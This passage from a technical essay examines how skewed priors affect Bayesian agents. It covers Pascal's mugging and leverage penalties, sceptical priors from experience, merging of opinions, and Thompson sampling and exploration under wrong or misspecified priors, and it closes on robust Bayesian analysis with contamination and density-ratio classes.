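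Hanson's rationale doesn't support a penalty for affecting ten people, since a teacher or a bus driver does that every day. With Yudkowsky's constants, the limit on the chance of affecting ten people is 100/10, which is more than 1 and so no limit. But the plain 1/N penalty, which I used above for simplicity, does penalize this case.

### Where the removed weight goes

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so when a penalty takes weight from one hypothesis, the others gain. Suppose an agent has three hypotheses, and one describes so much influence that the penalty reduces its weight almost to nothing. The other two then share almost all the probability.

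| | Ordinary | Bad | High-influence | Odds of bad against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1 to 10 |
| After the penalty and rescaling | 0.909 | 0.091 | about 0 | 1 to 10 |

The bad hypothesis is now nine times as probable, although the agent has learned nothing about it. Its odds against the ordinary hypothesis haven't changed, because rescaling divides both weights by 0.11.

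Only the odds matter to an agent that maximizes expected utility. If the high-influence hypothesis makes staying and changing equally good, changing is better by 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.047 before the penalty and by about 0.427 after it. The agent therefore changes in both cases, and would have stayed in both if the odds had favoured staying.

A rule that depends on the weights themselves can give a different answer. With a probability threshold of 0.05 (unrealistically high, but the arithmetic is the same for smaller numbers), the agent would ignore the bad hypothesis before the penalty but have to count it afterwards. Anyone using both repairs should therefore decide which to apply first.

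### Pascal's Muggle

The penalty's more serious fault is that it can outweigh good evidence of great influence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) people. His target gives this a prior of one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears a hole in the sky, and people scream in the next street. The target accepts that the mugger has remarkable powers but still refuses, because he remains certain that paying won't save a googolplex people.

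Given his prior, the target has made no mistake. Evidence can overcome a very low prior. Anyone who tosses a coin 100 times ends up believing in a sequence that had a prior probability of 2^−100, because watching the tosses supplies the 100 bits of evidence needed. But overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 3.3 googol bits. Even Yudkowsky's absurdly generous ceiling on what a century of sensory data could provide, a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) to 1, is nowhere near enough. Long before the evidence reached the required strength, it would be more likely that the target's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole experience.

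A few days later the same man, who works at a physics institute, hears from a colleague that she has explained dark energy. Her equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support around a googolplex people, if we don't destroy ourselves first. Because that would give people now alive enormous influence, he tells her that the equations must be wrong.

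Judged by the evidence, this prior is skewed. Any rival theory that gives us less influence beats hers unless it is about a googol bits more complicated. Even the theory that her equations fit by coincidence does better, because matching a petabyte of data by luck adds at most 8 × 10^15 bits of improbability, far less than a googol. The penalty was supposed to stop a stranger's unsupported claim from governing a decision, but here it leads a physicist to favor coincidence over a well-supported theory.

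The fault depends on scale. Yudkowsky also considers the universe as astronomers describe it, with about 10^80 atoms within reach, and supposes very loosely that they could support 10^80 centuries of life. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and the prior probability of being among the few who settle the fate of all the rest is around 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. Looking around a room on Earth provides experiences that, taken at face value, hardly anyone else in the history of the universe would have.

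So the penalty allows a person to believe he has influence on that scale, provided his experiences are at least as rare as the position he believes he occupies. Yudkowsky warns that people can reason themselves into the Muggle's position even when the numbers are far smaller than a googolplex. Someone who starts with odds of a million to one against his being important, and then dismisses all contrary evidence as the sort of thing a deluded person would believe, will never change his mind either.

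One defence of the Muggle is that he may be right. If a googolplex people exist, a great many of them will hallucinate a torn sky, and almost everyone who thinks he can save that many people will be mistaken. This is a reasonable answer to the mugger, but a much less persuasive one to the physicist's colleague, whose equations other laboratories can check.

### Paying without believing

The Muggle can also act sensibly while keeping his beliefs. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The probability that he is telling the truth then rises from 1/N to about 10^9/N. With N lives at stake, paying five dollars saves about a billion lives in expectation, so the Muggle pays while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying. He would pay just as readily if the mugger named a larger number, because N cancels out and his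 willingness depends only on the strength of the evidence.

If L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, the full expression for a far-fetched hypothesis is approximately

contribution = k × L × c × u.

An error in the prior has the same effect as evidence of the same strength. An agent whose prior overrates the mugger's story by a factor of a billion will pay him without seeing the sky split, for the same reason that an agent with a sound prior will pay after seeing it.

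Yudkowsky finds the reasoning suspiciously clever and is uneasy about someone who pays while claiming that the money has almost no chance of doing any good. Oddly, the Muggle acts on the mugger's word only when N lives depend on it. Suppose the mugger adds, under the open sky, that if he is telling the truth, a certain outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. Most people would at least look up the odds. The Muggle has no reason to, because a race has ordinary stakes and he still thinks the chance that the mugger is truthful is about 10^9/N.

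Critics of the penalty conclude that people don't hold such beliefs at all. In their view, people refuse the mugger, and feel uneasy about paying for a minuscule chance of saving any number of people, because their utility is bounded. This explanation is simpler, but it brings back the difficulties with ceilings on utility.

### Revising the prior after the fact

Yudkowsky himself prefers to admit that the prior was wrong. If he had given something a probability of 10^−100 and then saw evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour, he would ask whether the evidence was weaker than it looked and whether he should ever have been so confident, rather than settle on 10^−90. If he saw the sky torn open, he would pay, listen carefully, and rethink how he assigns probabilities.

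This departs from Bayes' rule, which provides a way to update a prior but not to replace it. Yudkowsky accepts the incoherence as a consequence of limited computing power. He compares it to a case in mathematics, where a person may give a theorem a 50% chance, then hear of a lemma that obviously implies it and give the lemma and the theorem together 90%. A coherent agent couldn't do that, but people who can't see every consequence of their axioms often do.

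The mugger has an obvious comeback. If you would take me seriously after I tore open the sky, you must take me a little seriously now. Suppose you would then give his story a probability of 1 in 1,000, and you think there is a 1 in a trillion chance of seeing such a thing. The laws of probability require

P(story) ≥ P(torn sky) × P(story | torn sky) = 10^−12 × 10^−3 = 10^−15.

A googolplex lives multiplied by 10^−15 is still practically a googolplex, so the mugger gets his money without doing anything. Yudkowsky replies that he will revise his prior only for evidence he sees, not for evidence he is asked to imagine.

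It is hard to see why not. In the mathematical case, thinking of the lemma is enough to change one's mind. An agent that can predict how it would revise its prior has already done the reasoning, so limited computing power no longer excuses the gap between what it believes now and what it expects to believe later. Willingness to revise still helps an agent that discovers a mistake it didn't foresee, but only if something surprises it. The agent in the stay-or-change example may never be surprised, because both hypotheses predict the same 0.3 as long as it stays.

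### Refusing because of what it encourages

Another explanation for refusing the mugger relies on his incentives instead of the penalty. Robbers carry guns because people hand their wallets to robbers with guns. If people also paid anyone who claimed to control a googolplex lives, many more people would make that claim. A person choosing a general policy therefore shouldn't reward a stranger for naming a large number. The situation is different after the mugger opens the sky. Nobody who can do that needs to lie for five dollars, so paying him doesn't attract ordinary cheats.

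This gives the intuitive answer both before and after the display, and it probably describes how sensible people think. But if the agent's utility is proportional to lives saved, the harm of encouraging a few thousand liars is negligible compared with even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people. Incentives can determine the agent's choice only if something else has already reduced that chance or limited the value of those lives. Incentives are also irrelevant to the bad hypothesis in the stay-or-change example, because no one profits from the agent's belief and a policy of ignoring threats wouldn't make the threat less likely to be real.

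### A sceptical prior from experience

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar scepticism without counting deciders. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) begins with everyday examples, such as the website BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. An estimate of how much good an action does should move toward the average in the same way, and the rougher the estimate, the further it should move.

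Suppose that experience has taught you to expect the value of an action to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule averages the two figures, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance:

adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

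An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.099, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. This is harsher than the leverage penalty because a larger claim ends up with a lower value, rather than merely gaining nothing. It is also far harsher than assigning the estimate a 99.99% chance of being worthless, which would still leave a value of 0.0001X that grows with the mugger's claim. The reduction is much smaller for a precise estimate. If the error on an estimate of 10 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the adjusted value is about 9.9.

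The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme values extraordinarily rare. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that the right distribution for the mugger's case is neither normal nor log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If the chance of an action being worth more than x instead falls in proportion to 1/x, and harms on the same scale don't occur, the adjusted value grows roughly as the natural logarithm of X. That growth is slow, but the adjusted value still exceeds 10^100 when X is a googolplex. If the chance falls only as 1/√x, the adjusted value grows roughly as √X. With either curve, the mugger can win by raising his offer. Ordinary decisions provide little evidence about which of these curves is right for values so far beyond anything one has experienced.

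The spread of the prior matters a great deal even for ordinary charities. Another commenter, David Barry, took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the best 5% of charities of its kind. A typical charity of that kind would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they span only one. GiveWell acknowledges that too strong a prior means ignoring new evidence, and Karnofsky prefers informed intuition to an explicit formula for charities.

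Scepticism about extravagant claims has little effect on the stay-or-change example, because the example contains none. If the agent is warned that changing will bring a loss of 0.3, the same formula reduces that figure only to about 0.275. The agent also lacks the relevant experience, since it has always stayed and knows a great deal about staying but has never observed what happens to anyone who changes.

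### The comparison with Occam's razor

Some defenders of a sceptical prior adopt it before any evidence, as an assumption that an agent needs in order to make decisions at all. This looks like motivated reasoning, because the wish for manageable decisions is shaping the beliefs that should guide them. The defenders answer that we adopt Occam's razor in the same way. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely at the start, the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads. To learn anything from the 99 heads, we have to assume in advance that simple patterns are more probable, and we can't defend that assumption by pointing to its past success without assuming it again.

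The comparison shows that an agent can't avoid unproved assumptions, so resting on one isn't enough reason to reject a prior. But unlike a preference for simplicity, which lets the agent learn from the coin, a severe enough leverage penalty prevents the physicist from learning from his telescopes.

Usefulness is also a weak test, because priors that differ only slightly from Occam's razor pass it too. An agent could favour simple hypotheses with one exception, for a hypothesis it happens to like. It would learn about coins, planets and diseases as well as anyone else, and it could defend its prior in exactly the same words. The agent that gives the bad hypothesis 0.7 may have a prior of this kind.

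## When evidence corrects a skewed prior

An agent that only makes predictions can recover from a skewed prior, and the error it accumulates while recovering has an exact and fairly low limit. If the agent also acts, it may never recover, because its choices determine which evidence it sees.

### The cost of a bad prior in prediction

Suppose an agent forecasts a series of events, such as each day's weather, and is scored by log loss, a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was 1 in 100.

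Like AIXI, the agent forecasts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, P(x) the probability that hypothesis gives to the whole series x, and ξ(x) the probability the mixture gives to it. One term of the mixture is w × P(x), and no term is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w × P(x), and therefore

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln P(x) − ln w.

The penalties for single events add up to −ln of the probability of the whole series. The agent's total loss is therefore at most −ln w higher than that of someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start, however long the series is.

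If a skewed prior makes the true hypothesis's weight k times too small, this limit rises by ln k, so a millionfold error raises it by about 13.8. Even an agent that gives the truth a weight of 10^−50 incurs at most about 115 in extra loss over its lifetime.

Leike gives a simpler version for a sequence of 0s and 1s that the true hypothesis predicts with certainty. If the agent always guesses the digit it thinks more likely, each wrong guess at least halves the probability the mixture gives to the sequence. That probability can't fall below w, the prior probability of the true hypothesis, so the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses, or 166 if w is 10^−50. Under a complexity prior, switching to a language in which the true hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe raises the limit by only ten.

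Evidence is also unlikely to make a skewed prior much worse before correcting it. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, use the fact that the expected value of 1 divided by the true hypothesis's weight stays constant as data arrive. This means the weight has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, two people with different priors who watch the same data will end up making the same forecasts about the whole future, not just the next event.

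The condition is absolute continuity, which means that any event the agent gives probability zero must also have probability zero under the true distribution. If it holds, the total variation distance between the agent's forecast of the future and the true one shrinks to zero with probability 1. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that if the condition holds in both directions between two people's priors, the same conclusion holds under both priors, so each person is certain that they will come to agree.

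A prior can be extremely skewed and still meet the condition. If the true hypothesis has any positive weight w, the mixture gives every event at least w times its true probability, so every event that has positive probability under the true hypothesis also has positive probability under the mixture. Leike's example is the claim that all ravens are black. If it is true, an agent that gives the true distribution some weight will become almost certain of it, even though the claim covers infinitely many ravens and the agent only sees a finite number at any point.

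Giving positive probability to every possible set of data isn't enough, though. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads one third of the time. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, so no run can refute either of them. But they will disagree forever, because the first is certain that heads will make up more than half of all tosses in the long run, and the second is certain that heads won't.

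The theorem also gives no limit on how long agreement will take. It guarantees only that the observers will come to agree about what they will see, and they may still disagree about which hypothesis is true.

### Options the agent never tries

In the stay-or-change example, both hypotheses predict that staying will bring 0.3. Each period of staying therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and after n periods the odds of the bad hypothesis are

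(0.7/0.3) × 1^n = 0.7/0.3.

After a million periods, the agent with the skewed prior still gives the bad hypothesis a weight of 0.7. The agent with the reference prior, watching the same results, would still give it 0.001. Their forecasts of the results of staying have agreed from the start, so the merging theorem holds for them but doesn't bring their weights closer.

Modest evidence would make the agent change. Its odds against the ordinary hypothesis are about 2.33 to 1, and it changes once they fall below 1.67 to 1, so a likelihood ratio of 1.4 is enough. Suppose a neighbour would report that changing went well with probability 0.75 if the ordinary hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. One such report lowers the bad hypothesis's weight from 0.7 to about 0.61, and the agent changes. Seeing one successful change for itself would rule out the bad hypothesis. The weight stays at 0.7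 because the agent has no neighbour and never tries changing.

Other people's experience doesn't always correct a skewed prior. The dogmatic prior gives high probability to a world that punishes this particular agent for leaving its policy, and someone else's success is no evidence against such a world.

Leike proves that if a Bayesian agent gives the true environment some weight, its estimate of the value of any policy it follows converges to the correct figure. This is called on-policy convergence. It doesn't extend to policies the agent doesn't follow, so an agent may underrate another policy, avoid it for that reason, and never discover the mistake. Leike and Hutter conclude that an agent acting on a universal prior doesn't explore enough, and that AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely.

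The staying agent forecasts the results of staying perfectly, so it loses nothing as a forecaster, and it could never lose more than −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. But it thinks changing is worth 0.24, when changing is worth 0.8 if the ordinary hypothesis is true. By staying, it loses 0.5 in every period, or 500 after a thousand periods.

### Wrong priors in bandit problems

Research on bandit problems, the slot-machine choices described earlier, shows how much a wrong prior reduces the rewards of an agent that does experiment. Much of this research concerns Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and uses the result to update the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it would act on the less likely hypothesis and change 30% of the time, whereas an agent that maximizes expected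 utility would never change.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much reward Thompson sampling loses when its prior is slightly wrong. Over H decisions, it earns at most 2H²dB less in total than it would with the correct prior, where d is the total variation distance between the two priors and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two options.

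The proof compares two agents that differ only in their priors. At any step, their beliefs are on average at most 2d apart, so they choose differently with probability at most 2d. Over H steps, the probability that they ever diverge is at most 2Hd. The loss from diverging is at most B per step, or HB in total, so the expected loss is at most 2Hd × HB = 2H²dB.

Thompson sampling's loss can grow with the square of the horizon, H. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about H²d/2, a quarter of the upper limit, when average rewards are between 0 and 1, there are far more options than decisions, and d is far below 1/H. Under the 2Md guarantee for bounded utility, an agent that plans all H decisions together loses at most 2HBd. Thompson sampling is much easier to compute, but in the worst case it is about H times more sensitive to a small error in the prior.

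The agent can never lose more than HB, so the guarantee is informative only if d is below 1/(2H). For ten decisions, d must be below 0.05. The priors in the stay-or-change example are 0.699 apart, so the guarantee is uninformative there.

Simchowitz and colleagues also mention an informal argument that over a very long horizon, a Bayesian agent needs only a "grain of truth", meaning some tiny weight on the real environment. This is reasonable for Thompson sampling in an ordinary bandit problem, but not for Bayesian agents in general. The staying agent, for example, puts a weight of 0.3 on the real environment and never benefits from it.

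If an agent faces many problems of the same kind, it can use the early ones to estimate the prior for the rest. In a simulation with six options and ten decisions per problem, agents that did this were soon earning more than one that kept a wrong prior. This method puts the calibration standard into practice. It needs a supply of similar cases, as that standard always does, but the agent must also be willing to try every option in them.

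### Why large errors cost more in action

Liu and Li study what happens when the true hypothesis has a small prior weight p. Their hardest case, which closely resembles the stay-or-change example, has two hypotheses and two options. The safe option gives a reward half the time under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing by choosing it. The other option gives a reward slightly more than half the time under the true hypothesis and slightly less than half the time under the false one.

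Over T decisions, the worst-case loss from Thompson sampling is proportional to √(T/p). For a rough argument, let Δ be the amount by which the better option beats the safe one.

1. The agent tries the better option about once in every 1/p decisions, because that is how often it draws the true hypothesis.
2. It needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials to notice the difference, so learning takes about 1/(pΔ²) decisions.
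3. Each decision in the meantime costs Δ, for a total of about 1/(pΔ).
4. A smaller Δ makes learning slower but each mistake cheaper, and the total can't exceed TΔ. The loss is greatest when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = 1/√(pT), and it is then √(T/p).

In prediction, making the true hypothesis's weight a million times smaller adds at most 13.8 to the agent's total log loss. Under Thompson sampling, the same change multiplies the worst-case loss by a thousand, if the horizon is long enough for the formula to apply.

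Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, describe a case in which the agent hardly learns. Safe options give a reward half the time. A risky option gives a reward either three quarters or one quarter of the time. These two rates are equally likely, but the agent's prior gives the higher one a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of decisions.

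Suppose an agent has one safe and one risky option and makes T = 1,000 decisions. It tries the risky option only when it draws the higher rate, which has a probability of one in a million at each step, so the chance that it ever tries that option is at most 1 in 1,000. Half of all risky options are good, and the agent loses 0.25 per decision by missing a good one, so its average loss is about 0.125 per decision throughout. A forecaster with the same prior who observed a good risky option's outcomes would lose at most about 13 more than one with the correct prior.

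This result is compatible with older theorems showing that Thompson sampling's average loss per decision falls to zero. Cai and colleagues explain that the problem and the prior stay fixed in those theorems while the number of decisions grows. If the agent's prior stays at one in a million, it will try the risky option after about a million decisions on average, and can then start to learn. In their example, the prior gets worse as the number of decisions grows, so the agent always runs out of time. The new result is the relevant one for an agent with a limited number of decisions.

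Neglecting options that seem unlikely to be best is useful when the prior is sound. A news website with thousands of articles and only a few visits can't try every article on every reader. Over T visits, Thompson sampling tries any option whose chance of being best is below 1/T less than once on average, so in effect it has a probability threshold that falls as T grows. Like the thresholds discussed earlier, this one screens out bad options when the prior is right, but it screens out the best option when the prior is badly wrong.

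### When neither hypothesis is true

More evidence can also fail to help when the true model isn't among those the agent considers. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify how Thompson sampling behaves with two options and two models, where neither model has to be correct.

| Case | What the data favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both models recommend the same option, so only that option produces data | The agent takes that option forever, even if it is the worse one |
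| Self-confirming | Each model's recommended option produces data in that model's favour | Belief settles on one model, depending on the starting weights and early luck |
| Uniform dominance | Both options produce data in favour of the same model | Belief settles on that model from any starting weight above zero |
| Self-defeating | Each model's recommended option produces data in favour of the other model | Belief never settles, and the agent keeps switching |

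They illustrate the classification with a seller who is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. Suppose actual sales are 15 minus the price, with some random variation. The seller considers two models, 24 minus twice the price and 16 minus twice the price, under which the best prices are 6 and 4. At a price of 6, the seller sells about 9 units. The first model predicted 12 and the second 4, so the data favour the first. At a price of 4, sales are about 11, against predictions of 16 and 8, so the data favour the second. The seller eventually settles on one price and may settle on 4, which brings in about 44 per period instead of the 54 available at a price of 6.

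Now suppose sales are really 15 minus twice the price, and the two models are 12 minus the price and 8 minus the price. The best prices under these models are again 6 and 4. At a price of 6, sales are about 3, which is closer to the second model's prediction of 2 than to the first's 6. At a price of 4, sales are about 7, which is closer to the first model's 8 than to the second's 4. Whenever the seller charges the best price under one model, the resulting sales favor the other. In the long run, the seller charges each price about half the time and earns an average of 23 per period, although always charging 4 would earn 28.

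A better prior over the two models would help only in the self-confirming case, where it would make belief more likely to settle on the model with the better recommendation. In the other three cases, the prior has no effect on the long-run result as long as it gives both models a weight above zero.

The stay-or-change example lies on the border between self-confirmation and uniform dominance. Changing produces evidence for the true hypothesis, while staying produces no evidence for either hypothesis. An agent that used Thompson sampling would therefore eventually learn the truth.

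### Exploring on purpose

With a weight of 0.7 on the bad hypothesis, Thompson sampling has a 30% chance of changing in each period and a 97% chance of changing at least once within ten periods. Changing once reveals which hypothesis is true. With a weight of 1 − 10^−8, the first change would come after about 100 million periods on average.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, 2016) extends the method beyond bandits. The agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it over its effective horizon, and then draws again. For any countable class of environments that includes the true one, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still available shrinks to zero, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

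BayesExp, devised by the computer scientist Tor Lattimore, explores in a more organized way. It calculates the expected information gain of the most informative policy. If the gain is above a threshold, it follows that policy for a while, and otherwise it maximizes expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time. For the agent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected gain from a single change is 0.88 bits, because the change would settle the question. If the larger weight is 1 − 10^−8, the expected gain is only about 3 ten-millionths of a bit, but BayesExp will still try the change once the threshold falls below that.

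Both methods end the deadlock by trying options that look bad, some of which are bad. The agent can't wait for evidence that the danger is unreal, because staying produces none. If the bad hypothesis is true and changing causes permanent ruin, an agent using Thompson sampling still has a 97% chance of changing within ten periods.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that this danger is general. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. To be sure of that, it has to keep trying everything. In the strong version of the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes impossible, with probability 1. The agent is therefore either destroyed or ends up unable to reach any state in which it would be destroyed. For a person or an autopilot, the second outcome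 would mean a drastic loss of abilities, since almost any agent that can act freely in the world can get itself destroyed.

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best policy still available. An agent that has ruined its prospects, so that every future reward is 0 whatever it does, still counts as optimal because no policy could do better. To show that Thompson sampling's average loss compared with following the best policy from the start also falls to zero, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

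### When a trial is worth the risk

An agent can also decide whether to experiment by comparing what it would gain with what it would lose. Suppose the stay-or-change agent has n periods left and is considering one trial. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, the agent keeps the new way and gains 0.5 in every period. If the bad hypothesis is true and the damage lasts for one period, it loses 0.3 once and then goes back. With weight w on the bad hypothesis, the trial is worthwhile if

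(1 − w) × 0.5n > w × 0.3.

If the ruin is permanent, the agent loses 0.3 in every period, and the condition becomes

(1 − w) × 0.5n > w × 0.3n.

Here n cancels out, so the tipping point is still 0.625, however long the agent's future is.

| Periods left | Highest weight at which a trial is worthwhile, if the loss lasts one period | The same, if the loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
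| 2 | 0.769 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.625 |

When mistakes are temporary, a long future makes up for a skewed prior. Two periods are enough at a weight of 0.7, as in the earlier example, and even at 0.999 the agent needs only 600. An agent that maximizes its total expected utility will make the trial without any special method of exploration.

When ruin is permanent, exploring means acting against one's own estimate. If the agent with a weight of 0.7 has a single decision and uses Thompson sampling, its expected utility falls from 0.3 to 0.282 under its own prior but rises from 0.3 to about 0.45 under the reference prior. An agent with reason to distrust its prior might accept that trade-off. But the same random draw would ruin an agent with a sound prior if the danger were real, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two agents.

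Reducing the stakes of the trial is usually better than drawing at random. Suppose a hundred agents are in the same position and care about one another's results. If one tries changing and the others follow only if it succeeds, all hundred can gain but only one risks a permanent loss. Over a long future, the trial is worthwhile for the group at any weight below about 0.994. A trial that risks only a hundredth of one agent's resources works the same way, as long as the small trial reliably predicts the result of the large one.

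The agent may also not know whether the damage would be permanent. Suppose it has ten periods left and assigns the bad hypothesis a probability of 0.7, split between a version with temporary damage and one with permanent damage. The trial is worthwhile if the permanent version gets less than about 68% of that probability. A prior that exaggerates permanence can therefore keep the agent from experimenting even when the damage could only be temporary. Staying can't correct this error either, because both versions predict the same 0.3.

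## Testing how much a decision depends on the prior

An agent that can't count on evidence to correct its prior can still check whether its decision would change under a different prior. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. They replace the single prior with a class of priors, work out the conclusion under each one, and see how much the conclusions vary. This exposes many fragile decisions, but a bad decision can still appear robust if all the priors in the class are too close to a skewed prior.

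### Varying the prior

The statistician James Berger gave the main reason for testing a decision against different priors in 1984, arguing that nobody can quantify a prior without error, especially in a finite amount of time. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) divides the methods that followed into local and global ones. A local analysis measures how fast the conclusion changes as the prior starts to shift. A global analysis finds the highest and lowest values the conclusion takes across a whole class of priors.

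Some conclusions change little when the prior is slightly wrong. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe a bag of 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the trick coin is 1/(1 + 101 × 2^−10), or about 0.91. If the person thinks the bag holds 100 coins, the answer barely changes. But someone who thinks it holds a million coins gives the trick coin a probability of only about 0.001 after ten heads, rising to 0.999 after thirty.

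The result of the analysis depends on which priors the class includes. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, repeats Berger's advice from a 1994 review that a class should be easy to specify and interpret, easy to compute with, extensible to problems with more unknowns, and large enough to reflect the agent's uncertainty about its prior. He describes the usual aim as building a neighbourhood around a sensible prior. If the central prior isn't sensible, the neighbourhood may not contain a better one.

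### The contamination class

The best-known neighbourhood is the contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied in detail. It contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the base prior, ε is the share of it that might be wrong, and q is the contamination. In the widest version, q can be any distribution over the hypotheses. Berger and Berliner also consider narrower versions, such as one in which q must be symmetric with a single peak.

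The highest and lowest probabilities that a hypothesis H can have after some evidence follow from Bayes' rule. Let m be the probability of the evidence under the base prior, and p the probability of H after the evidence, again under the base prior. Let L be the probability of the evidence if H is true, and R the highest probability that any rival hypothesis gives it. If q puts a share t of its weight on H, then

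P(H | evidence) = [(1 − ε)mp + εtL] / [(1 − ε)m + ε × (probability of the evidence under q)].

To make this as large as possible, put all of q on H. The contamination then adds the same amount, εL, to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1, which raises it. To make it as small as possible, put all of q on the rival that best predicts the evidence, which adds εR to the bottom and nothing to the top. So

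highest = [(1 − ε)mp + εL] / [(1 − ε)m + εL]

lowest = (1 − ε)mp / [(1 − ε)m + εR].

The statistician Peter Huber published this result in 1973, according to Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*. Before any evidence, m, L and R all equal 1, and the range runs from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε.

### A class centred on the wrong prior

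The agent in the stay-or-change example gives the bad hypothesis a weight of 0.7 and would change if the weight fell below 0.625. If it allows for a 10% error in its prior, the weight ranges from 0.63 to 0.73. Staying is better throughout that range, so the decision counts as robust at that error level. With a 20% error, the range is 0.56 to 0.76, which extends below 0.625, so the agent can see that its decision depends on the prior.

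| Base weight of the bad hypothesis | ε | Range of weights | Range of expected utility from changing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 to 0.73 | 0.216 to 0.296 | Always stay |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.192 to 0.352 | Depends on the prior |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.792 to 0.992 | 0.006 to 0.166 | Always stay |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0009 to 0.1009 | 0.719 to 0.799 | Always change |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0008 to 0.2008 | 0.639 to 0.799 | Always change |

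With an ε of 0.1, the agent with the skewed prior and the agent with the reference prior both pass the test, although they make opposite choices, because each has checked only the priors close to its own. The first agent's class of priors doesn't include the reference prior until ε reaches about 0.9986, and by then the range runs from 0.001 to almost 1.

A decision's dependence on the prior is also harder to detect when the prior is more skewed. With a base weight of 0.7, the dependence appears once ε exceeds about 0.107. With a base weight of 0.99, ε has to exceed about 0.369. The required ε never rises above 0.375, because a contamination that large can always give the ordinary hypothesis enough weight to justify changing. But few people who trust their prior would allow for a 37.5% error in it.

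The agent could choose ε by asking how the prior might have gone wrong. If the weight of 0.7 came from an arbitrary choice of description language, the likely error is a few bits of description length. Such an error multiplies the odds of the bad hypothesis instead of replacing a fixed share of the prior. The density-ratio class, which DeRobertis and Hartigan proposed in 1981 and Pericchi lists, suits this kind of error better. It sets upper and lower limits on the weight of each hypothesis and includes every prior that fits between them after rescaling.

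Suppose the limits allow the odds of the bad hypothesis to be wrong by up to ten bits, a factor of 1,024, in either direction. The skewed prior's weight of 0.7 then becomes a range from about 0.002 to 0.9996. Lowering the odds by half a bit, a factor of 1.4, is enough to reverse the decision, so it fails the test. The reference prior gives a range from about a millionth to 0.51. The agent using that prior should still change anywhere in this range, so its decision passes.

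But this test works because 0.7 is close to the tipping point. An agent that gives the bad hypothesis odds of 100 million to 1 would still have odds of about 98,000 to 1 after a ten-bit correction, and would stay. The test can reveal the dogmatic prior only if someone suspects an error about as large as the one it contains.

Evidence can move the class, as when the good report from the neighbour described earlier lowers the base prior's weight from 0.7 to about 0.61. With ε at 0.1, the formulas give a range from 0.53 to 0.64, so most, but not all, of the class now supports changing.

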